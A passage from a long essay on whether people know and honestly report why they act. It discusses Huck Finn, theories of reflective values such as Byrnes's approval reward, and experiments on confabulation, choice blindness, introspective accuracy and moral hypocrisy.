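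*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) raises a second objection, that Arpaly mistakes a provisional commitment to principles for a lack of them. Huck believes in loyalty to friends, though he thinks property rights outweigh it. If his belief in loyalty moved him, he acted on one of his stated values against another.

Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, imagines instead a Huck who has the same deep feeling for Jim but overcomes it and hands him over. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible only for conduct that expresses what they truly care about. On that view, this Huck would escape blame, because turning Jim in doesn't express his real self. Few people would accept that conclusion. Rudy-Hiller rejects the answer that this Huck must care about property rights after all. By that reasoning, the unwilling addict, who presumably cares about pleasure, would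 be expressing himself too. Rudy-Hiller concludes that discussions of responsibility should drop the idea of a real self. If he is right, the praise the original Huck deserves for protecting Jim doesn't show which of his desires was most truly his.

### Excuses that come true

Huck acted well without knowing why. The philosopher John Doris thinks this sort of ignorance is so common that no theory of agency should require people to know their own reasons. In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), he collects evidence that people's conduct has causes they would never offer as reasons. For example, a candidate can gain votes by being listed first on the ballot, but no voter would give that as her reason for choosing him. If such influences are common and people can't detect them, a voter can rarely be sure that she acted for the reasons she gives.

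Doris still thinks people can act as agents, which they do when their conduct expresses their values. By values he means roughly the strong and lasting desires for things people want for their own sake and plan around. He allows that people can be wrong about their values. As Rudy-Hiller notes, Doris also allows that a person's values may conflict, and he thinks that someone who obeys a robber under threat isn't expressing her values.

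Doris thinks that talking with other people makes it less a matter of luck whether Ruth acts on her values, even though she doesn't know her own motives. People explain themselves to one another, challenge the explanations, revise them, and then try to live up to the result. An explanation can guide what someone does later even if it was false when they gave it. Suppose Ruth reaches for a doughnut the following Tuesday, and the same colleague asks what the occasion is. Ruth laughs and puts it back. Her explanation that Thursday's cake was for a special occasion was untrue, but it gave her a rule and a colleague who will hold her to it. If this goes on for a year, saving cake for special occasions will have become her habit.

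Doris can therefore accept most of (c). He can agree that explanations often come after the act, often misstate its cause, and are usually addressed to somebody. He denies only that they come too late to matter, because they affect what people do later. Cushman likewise thinks invented reasons can guide later choices, though in his account Ruth could invent them alone on the bus. Doris also agrees with (b) insofar as he puts no reflective ruler above a person's other motives, and he can leave (a) open, because a value in his sense could be a drive that plays an especially large role in someone's life. He disagrees with (d) because he thinks a stated value may be a poor report of what Ruth wants and still become part of what she wants once she has stated it to people who remember it.

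One difficulty for this view is that conversation may make people more faithful to their neighbours' values than to their own. If Huck had talked things over with the people of his home town, they would have helped him overcome his reluctance and turn Jim in. Doris could say that this conversation would have frustrated Huck's values instead of expressing them, but then Doris needs a way to identify those values that doesn't depend on how the conversation turns out. Doris's list of features (strength, persistence and so on) is an attempt at one. It gives no clear answer about Huck, whose loyalty to Jim is strong but only a few weeks old.

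### Better at checking than at arguing

The colleague's question helped Ruth because it exposed a weak excuse she hadn't examined. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think it is typical for one person to give weak reasons and another to examine them. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments with other people, and that it works poorly for seeking the truth alone because that was never its main use.

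People depend on what others tell them but can't trust everybody. A speaker can persuade listeners who don't fully trust her by giving them reasons, and they can protect themselves by checking those reasons. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to reason differently in the two roles. They expect a speaker to be one-sided, because she wants to win, and lazy, because she loses little by offering a weak argument first and improving it if anyone objects. They expect a listener to be more demanding but still persuadable, since a listener who rejected everything would learn nothing.

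If this is right, people should reason better in groups, where others look for flaws the speaker overlooks. The best-known test uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Most people choose the E, alone or with the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students the puzzle, 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the groups of five or six.

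Groups might do well just because everyone defers to the cleverest member, but a rough calculation counts against this. If each student has a 9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of six includes at least one who would is

1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 0.43

So even if every group had adopted its best member's answer, only about 43 per cent should have succeeded. Some groups apparently found an answer through discussion that none of their members would have found alone. The 75 per cent figure is rough because there were only twenty groups, but it is far above 43 per cent.

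Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people judge the same argument differently when they think someone else wrote it. Participants answered short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then read what they took to be other participants' answers and reasons, but for one problem the researchers secretly presented the participant's own answer and argument as another person's. Of those who didn't notice, 56 per cent in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the second rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their answer had been wrong than when it had been right, so they weren't just rejecting arguments because they seemed to come from someone else.

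The percentages may slightly overstate the support for the theory. People who don't recognise their own argument may be the ones who thought about it least, and a more careful group might have had less to reject. Still, Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts the pattern among them, because it holds that people use reasoning both to justify themselves and to evaluate other people's justifications. The press-secretary view doesn't predict it. If reasoning only served to defend what a person had already said or done, there would be no reason for it to become more accurate when the argument seemed to belong to someone else.

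Anyone can recognise the answer to a logic puzzle once somebody explains it, but few questions about motives have answers like that. Nobody at the table could check whether the occasion made Ruth eat the cake. Listeners also need a reason to object. Colleagues who want a slice themselves won't challenge the excuse, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that people who already agree tend to become more extreme when they exchange arguments. So the theory gives people reason to trust explanations that have survived questions from someone with a different interest, but little reason to trust the rest.

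Of the four positions here, this one accepts the most of (c). Mercier and Sperber think that people's reasons for their own conduct are mainly justifications, composed afterwards for others. They come close to Doris when they add that a justification commits the speaker by telling others what to expect of her. They also accept much of (b), since they treat reason as one specialized mechanism among many, not a superior faculty. They take no position on (d) or on whether all values are drives, as (a) claims. How well a person reasons does not settle which desires are really hers.

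### Wanting to be someone others would admire

People can also ask themselves questions by imagining what someone else would think. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom *Practically-A-Book Review* describes as a physicist and amateur neuroscientist, has based an account of reflective values on this habit. He studies human social motives partly to judge whether AI systems that learn the way brains do should have similar ones.

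Byrnes accepts (a) without reservation. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), he writes that an empty stomach makes people want food by releasing a hormone that acts on neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He thinks the desire for truth and justice depends on other neurons there, probably a centimetre or two away, which influence motivation in a fundamentally similar way. He expects readers to find this insulting. He then has to explain why the desire for justice feels like one's own while a craving feels like an intrusion. With Ruth as the example, the explanation goes like this:

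1. Every thought attracts or repels to some degree, which Byrnes calls its *valence*. When the thought of cake attracts Ruth, she starts looking for ways to get some.
2. The thought of cake differs from the thought of herself eating cake. The second, which he calls self-reflective, has a valence of its own, so it can repel her while the first attracts her.
3. It is innately rewarding when people she likes or admires feel good about her, and unpleasant when they feel bad about her. Byrnes calls this *approval reward*.
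4. Imagining their reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward. Since this is easy and immediate, people do it constantly. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised by 10,000 times a day, mostly without their noticing.
5. Thoughts about herself readily bring to mind how she looks to others. They therefore tend to attract her when she is doing something her friends would admire, and to repel her when she isn't.
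6. She experiences a desire as her own if the self-reflective thought that goes with it attracts her. If only the plain thought does, she experiences the desire as an urge.

*The Active Self*, an earlier post in the same series, explains the last step. People picture an inner agent who wants things and makes plans to get them. When Ruth notices herself planning to eat better, the thought "I am planning to eat better" is pleasant, so she keeps planning and concludes that she wants to eat better. When she notices herself scheming to get a second slice of cake, the thought is unpleasant and the scheming tends to stop. She therefore seldom catches herself planning to get cake, and the wish for it seems to her to come from outside. Byrnes thinks the inner agent is a useful fiction, so he accepts (b) as well.

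His own example is someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire the outdoors and find books embarrassing, this person will say he wanted a walk but gave in to his addiction to a silly novel. Among bookish friends, he will say he wanted to read but restlessness got the better of him. He has the same two desires whichever friends he is with.

This theory differs from the press-secretary view in holding that the favoured desires have more influence on what people do, because the best plans for changing one's behaviour involve thinking about oneself. Ruth might promise herself a film if she skips the cake, or sit at the far end of the table because she knows how she is around icing. A smoker who is trying to quit could in principle plan just as cleverly to smoke, for instance by visiting a friend whose house smells of cigarettes so that the smell would wear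 down his resolve. But to form that plan he has to think of himself as breaking his resolution, and the thought is so unpleasant that he drops it. Cravings can therefore lead only to quick plans that don't require such a thought, like emptying a bag to get at the cigarettes in the bottom.

Byrnes explains willpower in the same terms. A man lying in bed finds the thought of himself getting up attractive, but he also finds the pillow attractive. He can make himself get up by keeping his attention on the first thought until it crowds out the second. This sometimes fails, Byrnes proposes, because holding one's attention still is unpleasant, like holding up a heavy bag. The man has to make enough effort to keep the pillow out of his mind, but not so much that the whole plan becomes repellent. On this theory, people would press the button to remove a desire for heroin but not a desire for world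 peace because they dislike thinking of themselves with the first desire and like thinking of themselves with the second, whatever pressing the button would do for peace.

In this account, reflective values are drives, but they are sincere and they change what people do. Byrnes thinks an evolved instinct for self-deception, like the one Trivers proposed, is neuroscientifically implausible, and he no longer thinks wishful thinking explains the pattern either. He thinks people have both admirable wants and less admirable ones, rather than using the first to hide the second, and that approval has made the admirable ones easier to think about. He therefore rejects most of (c), though he grants that people often miss how much of their motivation is a wish to be admired. He offers no verdict on (d).

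Approval reward can also explain why people follow a norm even when nobody will ever know if they break it. Imagining disapproval still feels slightly unpleasant, just as a giant spider makes people nervous even in a sealed box. Alexander explained private donations to the rainforest as a way to keep the conscious mind convinced of its own kindness. Byrnes doesn't have to assume that the donations serve this purpose, because on his account imagining the approval is already rewarding.

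One commenter doubted that the desire for approval could explain why people punish those who break norms. Someone who punishes a liar gains approval only if onlookers take the punishment as a sign that she values honesty, and they will do that only if they have already seen people punish what they dislike. Approval could therefore keep the custom going but couldn't have started it. Sympathy for victims might have started the punishment of harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

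Byrnes replied that the custom could begin in ordinary quarrels. Suppose one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Each sister's campaigning makes the other less likely to get what she wants, so they get angry and treat each other as enemies, with no thought of approval. People who grow up among such quarrels learn that anger at a person is a sign of disliking what she does. After that, a boy whose friends love baggy jeans can win their approval, real or imagined, by mocking a stranger in skinny ones. The commenter found this plausible if Byrnes could explain how the brain moves someone from friend to enemy. Byrnes had already said that he hadn't worked that out in detail, and the first stage of his answer depends on it.

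Another reader pointed out that desires people disown can produce fairly sophisticated planning too. An alcoholic who hides bottles around the house and rehearses his excuses is using a lot of self-knowledge to serve a craving. Byrnes would probably say that the alcoholic must find the thought of himself drinking attractive at those moments, since he says the same of someone who invents excuses for staying in bed. But if successful planning is the evidence that the self-reflective thought was attractive, the theory can't be proven wrong on this point. Direct evidence is also scarce. Byrnes admits that the neuron groups he describes are hypothetical and that researchers can measure almost nothing in the human hypothalamus. Much of his support comes from introspection, which this dispute has put in doubt.

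If Byrnes is right, other people's approval does much to shape a person's reflective values. A boy who bullies to impress other bullies may be proud of it, plan it carefully and feel that it expresses who he is. Huck's conscience has a similar origin. Because he imagines everyone in his home town disapproving of him, returning Jim feels like what he himself wants to do, and his loyalty feels like a lack of spunk. Byrnes's account explains why Huck would feel this way, and Arpaly's gives a reason not to rely on that feeling when judging which desire did him credit.

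## Do people know why they act?

Huck believes he lied to the slave hunters out of weakness. Readers can suspect a better motive because Twain lets them follow Huck for weeks, but nobody can observe a real person that closely. Researchers address this problem by setting up the circumstances in which people act.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, a pretend consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, and many looked worried about the interviewer's sanity. Nisbett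 and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say Tide, an American brand. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. Some of these explanations may have been right. If 10 per cent would have said Tide anyway, about half of those who said it didn't need the cue, and the box may really have been their reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in their studies may often have been right that something other than the factor being tested mattered more.

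People also blamed things that had made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. They rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise, but 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain why they did something by working out what would plausibly cause behaviour like theirs. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have considered why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that her worst enemies hadn't come. Ruth could have arrived at "it was a special occasion" in the same way. It's a good reason for eating cake at a farewell, and a stranger who had only heard about the party could have suggested it.

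If this is right, strangers should explain people's behaviour about as well as the people themselves do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgement. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

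| Judgement | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but very inaccurate about the rest. The outsiders were no more or less accurate than the participants. But each correlation compares only five pairs of numbers, one for each detail, so the low correlations are very imprecise. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes.

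Smith and Miller also questioned what the stockings show, and Newell and Shanks (2014) develop their objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Suppose a shopper inspects the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. The pairs are identical, so none seems worse and she ends up with the one on the far right. Her decision depended on judgements of quality, as she says, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice. For a fair test, the interviewers needed to ask about whatever triggered the decision at the moment of choosing, but they never asked people whether they had compared the pairs one by one.

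This is a strong objection to the most famous version of the experiment, but it doesn't show that the shoppers were right about everything. Anyone who thought the last pair was better made was wrong. And some people chose the pair on the far left, which nobody would have done if everyone had followed this rule. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, the shopper may know how she decided without knowing what caused her to decide that way.

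Some researchers doubt that Newell and Shanks have shown hidden influences to be rare. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that weak tests of awareness limit the evidence, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is. They add that, given how the mind is built, gaps between thinking and reporting on one's thinking are likely. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, also welcome stricter methods but reject the wider scepticism about hidden influences. This debate doesn't settle how often people are wrong about why they act, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions of what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

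### The chicken and the shovel

The missing information is easier to identify in split-brain patients. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half produces speech, controls the right hand and receives visual information from the right of where the eyes are looking. The right half controls the left hand and receives visual information from the left.

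In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

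The researchers knew that the shovel went with the snow, but the half of P.S.'s brain that produced speech had not seen the picture of snow. It had seen the claw and his hand pointing at a shovel, and P.S. put together an explanation that fitted both. Gazzaniga's hypothesis, as NEJM Clinician summarises it, is that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even when it gets the reasons wrong.

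Later work suggests that the two halves of the brain can sometimes still share information after this surgery. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report, by speaking or with either hand, that a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of vision, and roughly where. The patients couldn't compare a shape on one side with a shape on the other. Pinto and colleagues argued that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. Other researchers suggest that information may have crossed by deeper pathways, or that patients learned to give themselves cues. In 2025, researchers reported on a patient who still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum. The two halves of that patient's brain worked together much as they do in people who have never had the operation.

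These findings mean that nobody can tell from the name of the operation alone what information reaches the speaking half of a patient's brain. But they don't explain away what P.S. said. If information about the snow had reached the part of his brain that produced speech, he would have had a better reason for choosing the shovel, and he didn't give it.

P.S. shows that a person can give a fluent explanation without knowing the facts it needs or feeling that anything is missing. But only a few such patients have taken part in detailed research, most of them after years of epilepsy. Their surgeons created the gap in their knowledge by cutting fibres that are intact in other people. So the research can't show how often Ruth's explanations lack the facts they need, only that she might not notice if they did.

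### Defending a choice you didn't make

A Swedish group led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to study healthy people that avoids the dispute about stockings. The researchers get people to explain a choice they never made. The reasons people give can't have caused that choice, so the researchers don't need to know what caused the real one.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the first version of the experiment. 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. On some trials, the experimenter then gave them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three of these he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had preferred the face they hadn't chosen. The researchers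 call this *choice blindness*. The explanations for swapped and unswapped faces didn't differ in emotion, detail or confidence. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were too polite to say so.

People care little about faces shown in a laboratory, so the group moved on to opinions. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed people's answers to moral questions, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked voters about twelve issues that divided the left from the right (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). While each person filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a second set of answers favouring the other side and stuck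 it over the first. Someone who wanted higher petrol taxes might then have to explain why the taxes should be lower.

The 113 voters in the altered group corrected only 22 per cent of the changed answers they had to explain. When they corrected one, they thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. The final tally put 92 per cent of the group on the opposing political side, and they all accepted the result as their own. Those who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at catching the changes.

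The researchers also report that 48 per cent were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes the 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent switched sides, 19 per cent went from certain to undecided, and 6 per cent went from undecided to having a preference. In total, 35 per cent changed their position, which is remarkable for a conversation with a stranger.

In Argentina, secretly altering people's answers to political questions had no clear effect on how they meant to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes how three trained magicians questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election and changed some of their answers. These voters detected 40 per cent of the changes, and nobody who had a preferred candidate abandoned him. In an online version that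 3,106 people completed, 5 per cent of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, against 3.9 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Some voters said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, and others said the questions had missed what they really believed. So it seems people can be led to defend a policy answer they didn't give and still know whom they want to win.

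Detection rates also vary a good deal. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people corrected 58.4 per cent of the changes to their political answers. In the online study, Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they let the alterations stand. The researchers take this as a sign of unconscious detection. But the altered answers were all close to the middle of the scale, and people tend to be less sure of lukewarm opinions, which may explain the difference instead.

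Opinions changed through choice blindness can last at least a week. This counts against the objection that choice blindness only shows people are careless about opinions they barely hold, since the new opinions should then disappear as easily as they came. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered the political answers of 140 people. They asked one group only to confirm the altered answers, and the other to give arguments for them as well. People corrected about half of the changes. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, opinions in both groups had shifted when people rated the same issues later in the session and again a week afterwards, with the largest shift among those who had argued for the altered answer. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced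 by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, an earlier two-session experiment, found the same pattern.

Random answers wouldn't keep moving in one direction for a week. The stronger effect of arguing also suggests that people partly persuaded themselves, as Cushman's participants seem to have done about holidays they had never chosen. But some of the shift may come from false memories. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people failed to notice that an answer had been altered, they later misremembered it 70 per cent of the time, nearly always in the direction of the alteration. They misremembered 19 per cent of unaltered answers. Someone who wrongly remembers having always favoured lower petrol taxes has a reason to keep favouring them.

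All this shows that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with what they chose. It is weaker evidence that their reasons are usually false. People don't expect a researcher to change their answers, and outside a laboratory the answers they explain are nearly always their own. Asking a voter why she thinks petrol taxes should be lower is also at least partly a request for arguments. If she gives some good ones, she hasn't necessarily claimed that she was thinking of them when she marked her answer.

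### A hundred choices between flats

Researchers need ordinary choices whose causes they can measure to find out how often people get their reasons right. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table compared the homes on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them.

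The researchers then worked out how much each attribute had mattered from the choices alone. In the standard model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is how well the home does on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a large flat with a poor kitchen (0.9 for size, 0.2 for the kitchen) and a smaller one with a good kitchen (0.5 and 0.9). If her weights are 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen, the large flat is worth 0.715 to her and the small one 0.555. If they are 0.30 and 0.60, the values are 0.39 and 0.69, and she takes the small one. We can learn little from a single choice, but a computer can find the weights that best fit 100 choices. The researchers also tested whether people took shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute and ignoring the rest.

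People's reported weights matched the fitted ones more closely than they should have if people were mostly guessing about themselves. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes. In a third study, people chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch a trailer for one of their choices, and the average was 0.57. Many participants had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them lowers the three averages slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

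Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, in a way that favored the outsiders. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more for describing that person's weights accurately. Participants got no such bonus, but their correlations were still higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Nisbett and Wilson had said that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's, so by their standard these participants had some awareness.

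People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 per cent identified their method correctly, though about 17 per cent would have done so by guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others.

Earlier research on such choices found a weaker match between how people said they chose and how they did. Newell and Shanks mention thirteen stockbrokers whose stated weights for each factor correlated at only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their choices. They suspect that brokers in studies like this may have reported how important a factor is in the market, rather than how much they had relied on it, as the researchers intended. Morris and colleagues also point out that older studies assumed everybody used the standard formula, which fitted only 40 per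 cent of the participants in Morris and colleagues' own study.

The task Morris and colleagues used probably made self-knowledge easier than usual. Participants saw the attributes in a table, made the same sort of choice 100 times, and were told at the start to notice how they were choosing. Ruth had no table of the cake's features. Morris and colleagues add that people may prefer not to know, or not to reveal, what influences them in social situations. The task included no hidden influence, such as the order of the stockings, so the results don't show that people would have noticed one.

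We can therefore expect Ruth to be quite good at saying how much she generally cares about taste and price when she buys lunch. She is less likely to be right about why she ate a slice of cake on a particular Thursday. If the cake was within easy reach, she may not think to mention that.

### Reading one's own mind

Even if people often describe themselves accurately, they may not do so by looking inwards. Carruthers, who thinks that decisions are never conscious, argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we learn about our own beliefs, wants and decisions by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people.

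On this theory, the information that consciousness shares among the brain's systems is all sensory: what we see and hear, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech. One system that receives it works out what people think and want. He thinks this system evolved mainly to understand others, but we also apply it to ourselves. Beliefs and decisions aren't sensory, so they never appear in the shared information, and the system has to infer them. Because it does so quickly and unconsciously, the result feels like direct knowledge.

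Suppose Ruth wonders whether she really cares about her health. She pictures her father in hospital, feels dread, and tells herself that she ought to book a check-up. From this she concludes that she does care. A friend who could share these experiences would conclude the same. Ruth and her friend learn what she cares about in the same way, but Ruth knows herself better because she has more evidence.

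The experiments fit this fairly well. *Telling More Than We Can Know* describes a study by the psychologists Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who thought they had written freely moved towards the view in the essay, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their view had been the same. If they could consult their attitudes directly, they should have noticed the change, but they would have no reason to notice it if they inferred their attitudes from what they had just written. *Depolarizing American voters*, which found choice blindness in the United States, likewise proposes that participants interpret their own survey answers and infer the reasons for them.

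The high correlations in the homes study don't refute Carruthers either. The observers saw only which homes a participant chose. The participant had also felt her heart sink at a tiny kitchen and heard herself think "not next to a motorway". Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is more likely, but they admit they can't rule out inference from private information.

The theory risks fitting any result, since it predicts accurate reports when the evidence is good and false ones when the evidence is misleading. But it also makes a riskier prediction. If we use the same system to understand ourselves and others, people who have trouble understanding other minds should have about as much trouble understanding their own. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Carruthers also has to explain reports of thoughts without words or images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave people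 beepers and asked what had been in their minds when the beeper went off, and some described such thoughts. Carruthers replies that they were interpreting themselves, based on what they were doing and looking at. He could be right, but it would be hard to prove this to someone who is sure she just had the thought.

Matt King and Carruthers (2012) argue that the theory also causes trouble for philosophers who rest responsibility on conscious endorsement. On such a view, Ruth is responsible for declining the cake because she consciously endorsed her wish to decline it. But if Carruthers is right, no endorsement is ever conscious. Ruth is conscious only of a sentence, such as "I'm glad I care about this", and a warm feeling. These may be signs that she endorses the wish, or she may have misread them. Anyone who makes conscious endorsement a condition of responsibility would then have to conclude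 that nobody is responsible for anything. The alternative is to accept unconscious endorsements and explain why they represent Ruth better than her unconscious appetite for sugar does.

The second option fits some of these theories fairly easily. Bratman's policies represent Ruth because they organise her life over months, and they can do that whether or not she is thinking about them. Frankfurt already accepted that people shut out desires without being aware of it, and the lack of inner opposition he later relied on needn't be conscious either. The argument is more damaging to the common picture of reflection as a moment when a person steps back, sees her desires plainly and knowingly takes sides.

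Carruthers's theory also makes wholeheartedness harder to recognise. A man may tell himself that he is fully committed to his career and notice no reluctance, while much of what he does suggests otherwise. On this theory, he is sincere but has misinterpreted himself. His wife, who has watched him sigh at his desk every Sunday evening, might judge his commitment more accurately.

On Carruthers's theory, inner speech can still affect what people do. If Ruth says to herself "I'll leave it today", she may interpret this as a decision. Like most people, she wants to do what she has decided to do, so she may leave the cake. The sentence would then have helped cause her action, even though it wasn't itself the decision. Velleman thinks people want to act in accordance with reasons, and this desire could work in much the same way.

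### Wrong without being flattering

People have patchy access to their motives, so conscious reasoning could be acting as a press secretary. But these experiments don't show that it is, and some suggest it isn't. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which people had little reason to protect their self-esteem, and they still found plenty of errors. Praising the knit of a stocking doesn't make anyone look good. The Swedish voters argued for their opponents' policies, which a press secretary wouldn't do.

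In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people even gave a false explanation that made them look worse than the truth would have. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and friendly, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. His looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. They denied that their dislike of him had affected how they heard his accent, and said instead that his accent and appearance had made them like him less. In fact, they had disliked him for treating his students badly.

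Sometimes a false explanation is also convenient. The more bystanders there are when somebody needs help, the less likely each of them is to give it. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked the subjects of their experiments, in every way they could think of, whether the presence of others had influenced them. The subjects always said no. Someone who has just failed to help a stranger has an obvious motive for giving that answer. But people who only heard the experiments described, and had nothing to excuse, also said that the presence of others would make no difference. A mistaken theory about bystanders is enough to explain both answers. To show that people also shape their explanations to look good, researchers would have to vary the consequences of answering honestly, or who hears the answer, and see whether the explanations change.

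## Are the reasons people give shaped to impress others?

The press-secretary view makes predictions that could show whether people such as the bystanders are protecting their reputations or are simply mistaken. If people explain themselves mainly to look good, their mistakes about themselves should usually be flattering and should get bigger when there is somebody to persuade. People who believe their own flattering stories should also be more persuasive than people who don't, because otherwise a sincere mistake would have no advantage over a lie.

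### A fair coin with unfair results

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues (*In a Very Different Voice*, 1997) looked for flattering mistakes by offering students a small temptation. Each student had to assign one task to herself and another to a stranger. One task could earn a raffle ticket, and the other was dull and earned nothing. She chose alone, and the stranger would never know that anyone had chosen. Of the first 20 students, 16 took the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral.

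The researchers suggested a coin toss to another 20 students. Ten tossed one, and nine of those ten got the better task. A fair coin would favour nine or more people out of ten only about once in a hundred tries. If it favoured five of them, four of the five who lost must have ignored the result.

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes a study in which people rated their decisions from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right). Those who took the better task after tossing a coin gave themselves 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without tossing. Some of the coin-tossing group had won honestly, which would raise the group's average, so in a later study the researchers watched secretly through a small window. People who had tossed the coin and cheated still gave themselves 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who hadn't tossed it.

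Batson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, labelled the sides of the coin to rule out the possibility that the cheats had confused them, and the results were no fairer. But people who tossed the coin in front of a mirror took the better task only half the time. Earlier research had found that mirrors make people compare their behaviour with their own standards, and Batson and colleagues concluded that people usually stay comfortable by avoiding that comparison. The groups were small, as Sie points out, so the true figure could be well above or below half.

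The mirror had the opposite effect when nobody had mentioned fairness beforehand. People behaved less morally and adjusted their standards to match, and four of them said the most moral choice was to take the better task themselves.

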